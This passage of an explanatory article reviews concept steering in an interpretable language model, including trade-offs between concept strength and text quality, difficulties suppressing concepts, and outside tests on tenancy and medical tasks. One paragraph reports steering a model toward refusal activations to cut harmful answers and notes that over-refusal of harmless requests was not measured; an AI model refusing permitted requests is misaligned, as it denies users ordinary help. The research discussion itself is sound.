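Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. Even after the repair, its combined score only about matched the score from prompting the weaker pretrained model. In a shorter training run, the steering phases raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, so most of the improvement in the concept score seems to come from ordinary further training. The company doesn't say what share of concepts still fail to activate.

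In an earlier test with 100 concepts, *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found that steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

Removing a concept is harder than adding one. When the company subtracted the vector for a publishing concept, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely. The company now subtracts the concept's effect directly from the logits, and only for tokens that the concept promotes. This can suppress publishing words even when the information about publishing comes from the side channel, so successful suppression is weak evidence that the side channel is free of the concept.

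Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies these methods to harmful requests. Suppressing the concepts identified as responsible and copying the activations of a refusal such as "I cannot help with that" reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%, a useful degree of control for a model with no safety training. But copying those activations comes close to giving the model the refusal itself, so the result doesn't show that the named concepts caused the harmful answers. A fuller test would also count how often the method makes the model refuse harmless requests.

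### Tests outside the company

There is little independent evidence. Morishige confirmed that steering works on a simple example. Given a prompt about the most important thing to consider when renting an apartment, the model first wrote about location and nearby schools. After Morishige strengthened the tenancy concept, it wrote about unpaid rent and evictions. At a weight of 3 or more, the text became repeated tokens.

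*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tests the more demanding claim that changing concepts can correct a model's mistakes. It replaces Steerling's predicted concept activations with chosen values on medical tasks and also studies an ordinary language model. It concludes that such methods can't correct the models' errors, even when their internal representations are nearly perfect. The study describes all 33,732 of Steerling's concepts as medical, but they also cover law, technology, philosophy and other subjects, so it may not have chosen the best concepts to change.

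A failure on medical questions would be unsurprising even without leakage, because Steerling's named concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. Correcting "cardiology" from absent to present can move an answer towards the right topic, but it doesn't supply the right diagnosis.
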